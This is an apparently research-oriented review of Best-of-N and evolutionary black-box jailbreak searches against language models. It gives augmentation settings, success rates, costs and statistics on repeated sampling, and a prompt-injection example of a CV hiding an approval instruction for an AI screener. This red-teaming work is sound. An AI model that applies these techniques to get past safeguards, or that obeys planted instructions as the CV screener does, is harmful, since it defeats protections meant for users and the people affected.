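# Best-of-N Sampling and Evolutionary Search as Black-Box Attacks on Language Models

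## What a black-box attack search is

A black-box attack search is an automated way of getting a language model to do something that its developer trained it to refuse. A program sends the model prompts and checks each response, stopping when one does what the model's safeguards should have prevented or when it reaches its prompt limit. The attacker needs only the access an ordinary user has. In the simplest version, Best-of-N, the program makes random changes to the form of the same request until one version works. Evolutionary search instead builds new prompts from the earlier ones that came closest to working. Developers and outside researchers use both methods to test safeguards before malicious attackers do.

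### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers first train it on huge amounts of internet text, much of it objectionable, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They then train it further, which is called fine-tuning, to keep such material out of its answers. According to Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) in *HarmBench*, this often instils a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies harmful requests and declines them. Many developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs. The target model of an attack is the model together with any such safeguards.

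Models mostly refuse harmful requests that are made directly. Zou and colleagues gave 388 harmful instructions, without any attack, to five commercial models from 2023. Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2 complied with none of them, GPT-3.5 with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8.0%. But a model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer, so training can make a refusal very likely without making it certain. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers less likely rather than impossible. Repeated attacks rely on this hypothesis.

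A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks because the attacker is also the system's main user.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text as one run of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user overrides the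 instructions of an application's designer.

The same search can serve either purpose. Only the test for success changes, for example from whether the model wrote the harmful text to whether it sent the email specified in the planted text.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Most of the randomness in a model's output is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how randomly each next token is chosen. The program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly. At temperature zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. In ordinary use, the temperature is often well above zero. For example, Nguyen and colleagues ran two of their models at 0.8, the documented default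 of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A hosted model processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), citing work by Thinking Machines Lab, gives this as a main reason hosted models look random to users, and describes specially written GPU routines that remove the effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the problem as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, so it can matter at higher temperatures too. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ.

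The effects of rounding can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the batch size, while the standard deviation for another model of similar size stayed below 2. These results do not show how often rounding turns a refusal into compliance.

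### Three levels of access

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access.

With white-box access the attacker holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can compute gradients: how much a small change to any part of the input would change the output. The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced. It leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a short string of tokens, typically 20, which it then improves step by step. The aim is to make the model likely to open its response with an affirmative phrase, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on. Formally, GCG minimises

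$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P(\text{affirmative opening} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt. At each step the gradient gives, for every position in the string, a shortlist of replacement tokens that ought to lower this loss. The program draws a random batch of those single-token replacements, runs the model on each to find the true loss, and keeps the best.

The usual setting is 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations for one string. Mazeika and colleagues estimated 20 minutes per string on a data-centre GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. But a single string that Zou and colleagues fitted to 25 instructions on Llama-2-7B-Chat also worked on 84% of 100 new instructions.

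GCG cannot compute those gradients for a model whose weights are secret, but it can attack one indirectly, because strings found on open models sometimes work on closed ones. This transfer is erratic. Trying several strings in turn, Zou and colleagues succeeded on 86.6% of instructions with GPT-3.5 and on 2.1% with Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Running the optimiser for longer could also make transfer worse, because the string overfitted to the open models.

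Some services return token probabilities along with the text. An attacker at this middle level of access has no gradients, but can change a token at random, check whether the affirmative opening has become more probable, and keep the change if it has. Even when the model refuses, the attacker can tell whether the prompt came close to working.

At the most restricted level of access, the attacker gets only text, and this report uses "black-box access" in that sense from here on. The literature uses the term more loosely. NIST defines black-box attacks by how little the attacker knows about the system, and its black-box category includes attackers who receive confidence scores. A method that one paper calls "black-box" may therefore need probabilities that the service under test does not provide. Best-of-N needs only text, as Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) stress in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*,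 which introduced the method. Evolutionary search can also run on text alone, provided there is a way to score each response.

### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues argue that most successful prompt attacks share one structure, whatever their level of access. With the query written out as a step of its own, it runs:

1. Propose a candidate prompt, or a batch of them.
2. Query the target model and collect the response.
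3. Score the result by how close it came to the attacker's goal.
4. Use the scores to choose which candidates to keep and how to make the next ones.

GCG uses gradients to propose candidates and the loss to score them. In the search attack that Nasr and colleagues built, one language model reads a selection of past attempts and writes new candidates, another model returns a numerical score and written criticism, and a database stores the most promising prompts. They also ran a version that updates the attacking model's weights in response to the scores. People who write jailbreaks by hand follow the same loop but use judgement instead of a formula.

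Best-of-N leaves out step 4. Each attempt applies a new random augmentation, which changes the form of the request but leaves its meaning recognisable, and the program uses the score only to determine when to stop. No attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, so an attacker could send all of them at once. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, Best-of-N succeeded on more than half of the requests with every text model they tried, given 10,000 attempts per request.

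Evolutionary search depends on step 4. It ranks candidates by a score called fitness, then makes new ones by altering a high-scoring prompt or combining parts of two. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, but only if the score separates bad prompts from slightly less bad ones. If the attacker learns only "refused" or "complied" and every early candidate is refused, they all have the same fitness. Until one succeeds, the search has no more information to guide it than Best-of-N does.

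Both methods are related to older techniques in software security, such as fuzzing, which feeds a program random input and waits for it to fail. Nasr and colleagues trace fuzzing to a 1990 study of UNIX utilities by Barton Miller and two co-authors. They count it among the few cases in which attacking a computer system reduces to a simple search that relies more on machines than on human ingenuity. An attack on a language model needs some way to recognise a harmful answer, which is harder than recognising a crash.

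The division of attacks by access comes from research on image classifiers. From 2013, researchers used gradients to find small changes to a picture that made a classifier mislabel it, and others later found such changes without gradients. NIST sorts these later attacks into score-based ones, which use the classifier's confidence, and decision-based ones, which use only the final label. Score-based methods include evolution strategies and random walks, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks on language models will not necessarily need so few, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only change text by whole tokens. Nasr and colleagues also note that a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour greatly and in an unpredictable direction.

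### Requests, judges and success rates

Researchers measure an attack by running it on a fixed list of harmful requests that the target model should refuse. Two such lists recur throughout this literature.

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues made to test GCG, has two parts. One contains 500 harmful strings, and the attacker must make the model output a given string exactly. The other contains 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, and any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. Jailbreak studies mostly use the instructions. Because that list contains duplicates and near-duplicates, some studies, including one by Nguyen and colleagues, use a cleaned subset of 50.

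HarmBench is broader. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 510 behaviours:

| Type | Number | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A self-contained request, modelled on lists such as AdvBench |
| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected text |
| Contextual | 100 | A request plus a passage of background that it refers to |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request plus an image |

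HarmBench's requests cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. Search engines are least able to answer the contextual requests. One HarmBench researcher searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several lists, and found them for 50% of the AdvBench sample and none of the contextual sample. Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N on 159 standard requests and no contextual ones, so their success rates measure how often safeguards fail but are much weaker evidence of what an attacker gains when they do.

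A judge decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a check for stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the job, or a general language model with written criteria. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model as the judge for most of HarmBench. They count a clear attempt at the task as a success even if the result is wrong, such as malicious code with a bug, so that a model's lack of skill isn't mistaken for caution. Judges make mistakes, which matter more as the number of responses grows.

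The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR). With a budget of $N$, the maximum number of attempts allowed per request, ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. It can be much higher than the share of responses that are harmful. For example, suppose an attack makes 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, and 60 of the requests yield one harmful response each while the other 40 yield none. ASR@100 is then 60%, but 0.6% of the 10,000 responses are harmful.

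Papers also use ASR for other quantities. Mazeika and colleagues measure the share of test prompts that succeed with one greedy response each, so repeated attempts don't count. Zou and colleagues took single responses from the ChatGPT and Claude models but drew eight from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them qualified, so even the rates within one table are based on different numbers of attempts.

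### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let $p$ be the per-attempt success probability, the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If attempts are independent, $N$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success in } N \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

Nguyen and colleagues work this through for $p = 0.01$. One attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and 90 attempts give a success about 60% of the time, although each attempt is no more effective than the first. The chance of at least one success passes one half at the 69th attempt and 99% before the 500th. If a safeguard cuts $p$ to 0.001, the chance rises in the same way but about ten times more slowly, so the attacker needs about 900 attempts to reach 60%. A tester who tries each request once would see almost nothing wrong in either case. This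 is one way to read NIST's warning that evaluations may miss what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find.

The formula rests on two assumptions. One is independence, which means that the outcome of one attempt carries no information about the next. This assumption fails completely if an attacker keeps sending the same prompt to a deterministic model, because 90 attempts then have the same chance of success as one. It also fails in evolutionary search, which chooses each new prompt based on earlier results.

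The other assumption is that $p$ stays fixed. If a provider notices a run of suspicious prompts and suspends the account, $p$ drops to zero partway through the search. Also, $p$ describes a single request, while ASR@N covers a whole list of them, some much harder than others, so putting an average $p$ into the formula gives the wrong answer. If half of the requests in a benchmark have $p = 0.02$ and the other half can never succeed, the average is still 0.01, but ASR@90 is about 42% instead of 60%, and ASR@N can never exceed 50%, however large $N$ is.

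## Repeated sampling with random changes to the prompt

Best-of-N draws each attempt afresh, so it nearly meets both assumptions as long as the provider does not react to the attempts. Hughes and colleagues released the method in December 2024 and published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They came across it while testing models that accept speech. Changing one property of a recording, such as its speed or pitch, mostly failed against those models, but random combinations of changes succeeded if the program tried enough of them.

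### How the algorithm works

The program takes a list of harmful requests and, for each one, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random combination of augmentations and apply it to the request.
2. Send the altered request to the target model and collect one response.
3. Have a judge decide whether the response is harmful.
4. Stop if it is, or if this was attempt number $N$. Otherwise go back to step 1.

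Each attempt starts from the original request, so the changes do not accumulate and the five-thousandth version is about as readable as the first.

In symbols, let $x$ be the request, $A$ a random augmentation, and $Y$ the response that the model produces when it receives $A(x)$. The per-attempt success probability is

$$p(x) = P(\text{the judge marks } Y \text{ as harmful}),$$

where the probability covers both the choice of $A$ and the random sampling of $Y$. It is an average over every distortion the program might draw. Some distortions may have almost no chance of working and others a good one, and the attacker does not need to know which. With no limit on the budget, the first success takes $1/p(x)$ attempts on average, or 1,000 for a request with $p = 0.001$. Both sources of chance contribute, since resending the request unaltered worked far less often.

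### What the program changes

For text, Hughes and colleagues used three character-level augmentations. They set the strength of each by checking that people could still read a request with all three applied.

The first is scrambling. In a word of four or more letters, the program shuffles the letters between the first and the last, with a probability of 0.6. Take a harmless sentence:

> The museum opens at nine on Sunday mornings.

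One draw might give:

> The meusum opens at nnie on Snuday mronings.

The second augmentation capitalises letters at random, also with a probability of 0.6. The third replaces about 6% of characters with a neighbour in ASCII, the standard numbering of letters, digits and punctuation, so a "b" becomes an "a" or a "c". The rate is lower because these replacements quickly make a sentence hard to read. Changing capitals alone can produce more than ten billion versions of the museum sentence, so 10,000 attempts will almost never repeat a prompt.

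For images, the program prints the request as text in a picture. It picks a width and height between 240 and 600 pixels, scatters 50 to 80 coloured blocks over a black background, and chooses one of 104 fonts and the text's size, thickness, colour and position. If the text runs over the edge, the program draws a new picture. The harmful request appears only in the picture, and the text message just tells the model to follow the instructions in the image.

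For audio, people read the requests aloud, and the program then changes the recordings' speed (from about a third of normal to three times normal), pitch (by up to 20 semitones) and volume, and mixes in background speech, noise and music at varying levels. Most draws stay well inside those limits. For example, about two thirds shift the pitch by five semitones or less.

### The design of the experiment

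Hughes and colleagues ran the attack on 159 of HarmBench's standard requests. They allowed 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio, all at temperature 1. They tested eight models with text, six with images and four with audio. They switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

The researchers used GPT-4o to judge responses according to HarmBench's grading instructions. Because it sometimes flagged harmless responses, they excluded any response that was 50 words or shorter, mostly repeated the request, or contained phrases typical of attempts to decode the garbled text instead of answering it. People then reviewed every response the judge had flagged and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. The researchers describe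 most of the successes as comprehensive.

When the judge flagged a harmless response as harmful, the program stopped working on that request. If a reviewer later overturned the verdict, the request counted as a failure even though some of its budget was unused, so the final success rates are slightly too low. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large budgets.

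The other feature is how the researchers estimated success at smaller budgets. They randomly reordered each request's recorded attempts 100 times and averaged the results, a form of the statistical method called bootstrapping, rather than running the attack again for each value of $N$. But each successful record ends at its first success, so reordering can only move that success earlier. For example, a request first broken on attempt 1,000 counts as broken within 100 attempts in about a tenth of the reorderings. As described in the paper, the procedure therefore overstates success at intermediate budgets such as $N = 100$ but doesn't change the full-budget figures.

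### Results on the models of 2024

All the target models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are historical. The table gives the attack success rate at the full budget.

| Target model | Text (N = 10,000) | Images (N = 7,200) | Audio (N = 7,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71–72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 67% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
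| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 52% | – | – |
| DiVA | – | – | 87% |

The audio figure for GPT-4o comes from OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for spoken conversation. Hughes and colleagues report the figure as 71% in one place and 72% in another. DiVA is an open speech model built on Llama 3 8B. The text result for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 49.7% before rounding, just short of the "over 50%" that Hughes and colleagues claim for all eight text models.

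Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of 159 requests (0.6%) when each was tried once in plain form. Best-of-N raised the success rate to 41% within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 78% within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none of the plain requests, and the attack's final success rate against it was 28 percentage points lower than against Claude. The gains shrink as the number of attempts grows. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the curves and used it to forecast success at larger budgets.

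Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model tested with both. With 7,200 attempts each on GPT-4o, the success rate was 56% for images and 87% for text. The gap was narrow for Claude 3 Opus and wide for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the two Gemini models, however, the success rate was about ten percentage points higher for speech than for text at equal budgets. Developers therefore can't assume that safeguards tested on typed requests will hold equally well against images or speech.

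Circuit breaking is a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. It cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 94% to 52%, a large reduction by the standards of this experiment. Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan, combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. The standard attack had a 5% success rate against Cygnet, but a version adapted to Cygnet reached 67%.

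### What the attack cost

Hughes and colleagues also added up what they paid for the target model and the judge when running the text attack. Each cell below gives the attack success rate and the total cost in US dollars at 2024 prices.

| Target model | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64%, $3 | 85%, $32 | 95%, $321 |
| GPT-4o | 49%, $9 | 74%, $87 | 89%, $866 |
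| Claude 3 Opus | 66%, $13 | 85%, $131 | 92%, $1,311 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41%, $14 | 63%, $135 | 78%, $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18%, $22 | 42%, $217 | 64%, $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11%, $34 | 30%, $343 | 50%, $3,428 |

For GPT-4o, succeeding on about half of the requests cost $9, or roughly 11 cents per success. Later successes cost far more. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts added about $780 to the cost and produced about 23 more successes, at about $34 each.

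The table's cost figures for small budgets are probably too low. They rise in exact proportion to $N$, but the program stops working on a request once it succeeds, so the first 100 rounds involve many more requests than the last 100 and should cost more. The figures appear to be the average cost per round over the whole run, multiplied by $N$. Even if 100 attempts on GPT-4o actually cost several times $9, almost any attacker could afford them.

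The judge accounted for 95% of the cost of attacking cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a cheaper judge would have cut that cost sharply. Judging costs also help explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash cost more to attack than Claude 3 Opus. Flash refused more often, so more requests stayed in the run and needed judging.

### Adding an optimised prefix

Best-of-N can also be combined with other attacks. Hughes and colleagues tested it with prefixes, which are fixed pieces of material placed before the request and chosen in advance to work on many different requests. The table compares Best-of-N with and without a prefix at 6,000 attempts. The last column shows how many attempts the combined attack needed to match the final success rate of plain Best-of-N.

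| Medium and target model | Best-of-N | Best-of-N with prefix | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| Text, GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Text, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |
| Text, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |
| Images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.6% | 70.3% | 353 |
| Images, GPT-4o | 54.1% | 81.8% | 327 |
| Images, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 100% | 3 |
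| Audio, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 87.4% | 31 |
| Audio, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.4% | 94.3% | 24 |

For the first three models, the gains of 20%, 12% and 27% given in the paper's text are relative increases. In percentage points, they are 15, 11 and 12.

The prefix's share of the improvement varies. The text prefix for Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on 6.3% of requests by itself, so the combination achieved more than the two attacks' separate success rates added together. But the best audio prefix for Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on 76.7% of requests without Best-of-N, a higher rate than Best-of-N alone reached in 6,000 attempts. The last column leaves out the attempts used to find each prefix. An attacker can spread those attempts over many requests, but someone who wants a single answer would save fewer attempts than the table shows.

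### Runs on newer models

In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Hughes and colleagues describe the attack as "similarly effective" on reasoning models like OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that o1-preview and o1-mini became more robust to a variety of other attacks when they spent more computation on reasoning. In many cases, the share of responses in which the attack succeeded fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. The two findings are compatible, because longer reasoning may make each attempt less likely to succeed, but unless the chance reaches zero, Best-of-N can make up for some of the loss with more attempts.

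The clearest result on a 2025 model is for GPT-4.1-mini. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran the text attack on 159 HarmBench requests and scored the responses with two automated judges. After 200 attempts per request, the success rate was 83% according to HarmBench's own classifier and 76% according to the other judge. After 1,000 attempts, it was 92.6% and 88.6%. The older GPT-4o-mini had reached 85% after the same number of attempts in the original experiment, so the newer small model shows no sign of resisting the attack better. The comparison is loose because people reviewed the flagged responses in the original experiment.

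Feng and colleagues also attacked Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, and found success rates of 97.6% and 88.0% at 1,000 attempts, with the difference due only to the choice of judge. Both rates are broadly in line with the 94% that the original study reported for a model of the same size and family after 10,000 attempts.

In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, the same attack succeeded on small open-weight models with much less effort. They ran 100 attempts on each of 100 HarmBench requests, with no defence beyond the models' own training, and used GPT-5-mini as the judge:

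| Target model | Share of attempts that succeeded | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% | 62% |

Among requests that succeeded at least once, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 11 and 25, depending on the model. Using an average $p$ can also overstate how many requests repeated sampling will break. If every request to Gemma had a 4.3% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts would break almost 99% of them. The actual figure was 62%, because the successes were concentrated on the easier requests.

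*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested repeated sampling with up to 10,000 samples on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of these runs used a different augmentation, which adds random noise to the numerical vectors that represent the prompt inside the model. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, so the runs are better evidence of how success grows with repetition than of what an ordinary user could achieve. Biroli disputes that this growth follows a power law.

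None of these reruns covers a frontier model of 2026, and the nearest evidence concerns other automated attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates per attempt, counting a response as harmful only if at least four of five judges agreed. The strongest attack, an adaptive tree search that develops its more promising prompts further, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% on Claude Fable 5.1. A simpler attack, which sent a single persuasive message without using feedback, succeeded in 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6% of attempts on the same models, in that order.

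These rates show that automated attacks still sometimes worked on models of this generation. They can't be converted into a success rate for Best-of-N, because the attacks use meaningful changes to wording or strategy instead of random typos.

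## Where the variation between attempts comes from

Best-of-N works only if its attempts differ from one another, and random typos are just one way to make them differ. The response also depends on which tokens the target model happens to pick and on any defence around the model. Whether that response counts as a success depends on the judge. Each of these can vary or stay fixed:

| Source | What can change between attempts | When it stays the same |
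|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The augmentation | The program resends identical text |
| Target's sampling | The tokens the model picks | Temperature 0, apart from rounding effects |
| Defence | Its decision to block, or its rewriting of the request | A fixed rule or classifier sees an identical prompt |
| Judge | Its verdict on the response | A deterministic judge sees an identical response |

### Randomness outside the prompt

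Batching still causes rounding differences at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes them mainly to other users' traffic, which sets the batch size and is invisible to a single user and outside their control. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two hosted models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

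Two responses to the same request can differ in wording and still both be refusals. To measure how often the decision itself changes, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 unaltered harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Over five runs at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of requests received more than one verdict, depending on the model. At temperature 1 the range was 13% to 24%. Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge, including at least 9 of the 81 requests whose verdict changed on one model. Requests for copyrighted text changed verdict far more often than any other group, and requests about self-harm did so least often, so these figures probably overstate how often resending a request would extract something dangerous.

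A defence adds its own randomness if it samples its decision. Some defences instruct the target model to assess the request and answer it in a single response, so each attempt samples a new safety decision along with a new answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier studies of repeated attacks overlooked this source of variation. A separate classifier's decisions vary much less when the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested such a classifier on 100 requests, sending an identical prompt 100 times for each. It blocked every copy for 86 requests and passed every copy for another 10. An attacker facing this kind of defence usually has to change the prompt to get a different decision.

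Randomness in the judge changes the measured success rate but not the target model's behaviour. Monteuuis and colleagues asked their judge for ten verdicts on each response and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". With the judge at temperature 0, this gave the same success rates as a single verdict. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 lowered the rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. Their evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the sizes of these drops are rough estimates.

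### Changing the prompt and resampling the response

Hughes and colleagues measured how much the prompt and the target's sampling each contribute to Best-of-N by running ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it adds.

To test the augmentations, they sent each of the 159 requests 500 times in plain form at temperature 1 and compared the results with 500 augmented attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the augmented text attack succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate for plain resending, so the plain rate was about 7%. The paper's text gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude after the same number of attempts, so the two names are probably swapped in the text. The 56% was 22 times the plain rate and the 68% was 3.5 times, so the plain rates were about 3% and 19%.

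Augmentation also mattered for images and speech. Resending an unaugmented image of the request never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In speech, augmentation tripled the success rate on GPT-4o and raised it almost fivefold on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B without a defence, plain resending broke 52 of the 100 requests within 100 attempts, while Best-of-N broke 89. Repetition alone thus achieved far more against this small open model than against the commercial ones, leaving less for the augmentations to add. When a language model reworded the request for each attempt, 69 requests were broken, fewer than with Best-of-N's random typos, even though nearly every rewording was different. So the kind of change matters as well as the number of distinct prompts. Hughes and colleagues hypothesise that augmentations help by making the model's output less predictable,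 but this doesn't explain why typos should do this better than rewording.

Hughes and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on the target's sampling by keeping the augmentations and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0. On text, the final success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) to 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Image attacks followed a similar pattern, but the success rate of audio attacks fell more. They suggest that audio models filter their input heavily, which may weaken the augmentations' effect and leave the attack more dependent on sampling.

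They also removed both sources of variation at once by sending unaltered text requests 500 times at temperature 0. The success rate stayed flat on every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the commercial text models of 2024, then, random changes to the prompt supplied most of the useful variation, and could supply nearly all of it at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature is therefore unlikely to stop the attack.

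Too much variation can make an attack less effective. In the audio attack, each attempt draws six settings, such as speed and pitch, from a normal distribution whose standard deviation $\sigma$ controls how extreme the changes tend to be. Over 480 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Flash, $\sigma = 0.25$ worked better than either 0.1 or 0.5, and a temperature of 1 worked better than 1.2. One likely reason is that strong distortion makes the request hard for the model to understand. In separate tests, success fell almost to zero when the speech ran at more than three times normal speed, probably because the models could no longer follow it. With $\sigma = 0$, every attempt used the same settings. Success still rose with the number of attempts, but much more slowly.

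### Whether a successful prompt works again

A prompt that worked once usually fails when the attacker sends it again. Hughes and colleagues took each text and image prompt that had produced a harmful response and sent it 100 more times. The table shows the average share of repeats that produced another harmful response.

| Target model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
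|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| Mean of the six | 28.6% | 32.8% | 24.6% |

The paper summarises reliability at temperature 1 as 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Elsewhere it gives the text average as 32% or "approximately 20%". It also gives 47% for text at temperature 0, which its own table rows don't support. The audio figure is a mean from 200 repeats per recording on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Reliability varied widely between recordings, and the median recording worked again only about 2% of the time.

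At temperature 0, roughly a third of the text prompts worked nearly every time, and the rest almost never did. For the first group, the model's top-scoring tokens lead to a harmful answer. Assuming the original successes came at temperature 1, as in the main experiment, the other prompts had succeeded because the model happened to pick a less likely token at some point.

It helps to write $q(a)$ for the chance that a particular augmented prompt $a$ succeeds when sent once. The per-attempt success probability $p$ for a request is the average of $q(a)$ over all the augmentations the program might draw. Prompts that have already succeeded are not a fair sample of these, because a prompt with a high $q$ is more likely to be among them. Their expected reliability on resending is

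$$r = \frac{E[q(A)^2]}{E[q(A)]}.$$

If every version of the request were equally likely to work, $r$ would equal $p$, and a successful prompt would be no better than a new random one. If each version either always worked or never did, $r$ would be 1, and the attack would be finding stable weaknesses. Suppose instead that one version in 100 works 30% of the time and the rest never work. Then $p$ is 0.003, so the first success takes 333 attempts on average, but the prompt that succeeds will work again 30% of the time.

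The measured reliabilities suggest a mixture of this kind. Hughes and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N exploits randomness in the system "rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns". This is right in the sense that a successful prompt is often still most likely to get a refusal. But their audio tests show that successful prompts worked more reliably than very similar ones. Resending the same file to Gemini 1.5 Flash worked 14.6% of the time. Reapplying the same augmentation, which produced an identical-sounding recording with a slightly different waveform, worked 9.7% of the time. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" to the request reduced the rate to 2.5%, and speeding up the speech by 10% cut reliability to about a tenth of its original level. An attack's success therefore depends on chance both in which prompt is drawn and in how the model responds to it. These can be modelled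 with separate budgets for new prompts and repeats.

Blocking the exact prompts found in a test gives a developer limited protection, since many other versions could have succeeded instead. An unreliable prompt is still enough for an attacker who needs to get a piece of harmful text only once, though it makes a poor reusable jailbreak to share with others.

### Patterns among successful prompts

Hughes and colleagues looked in several ways for patterns shared by successful augmentations and found little. Such patterns could help an attacker search more efficiently or help a developer build a filter.

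For text, "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" gave models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts and asked them to describe each group. The descriptions showed no meaningful difference. For audio, the paper applied the same 480 augmentations to every request, and no single augmentation broke more than 4% of requests on either Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best hand-made combination of the most promising individual changes reached 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro. The paper also found no link between the topic of a request and the augmentations that worked on it.

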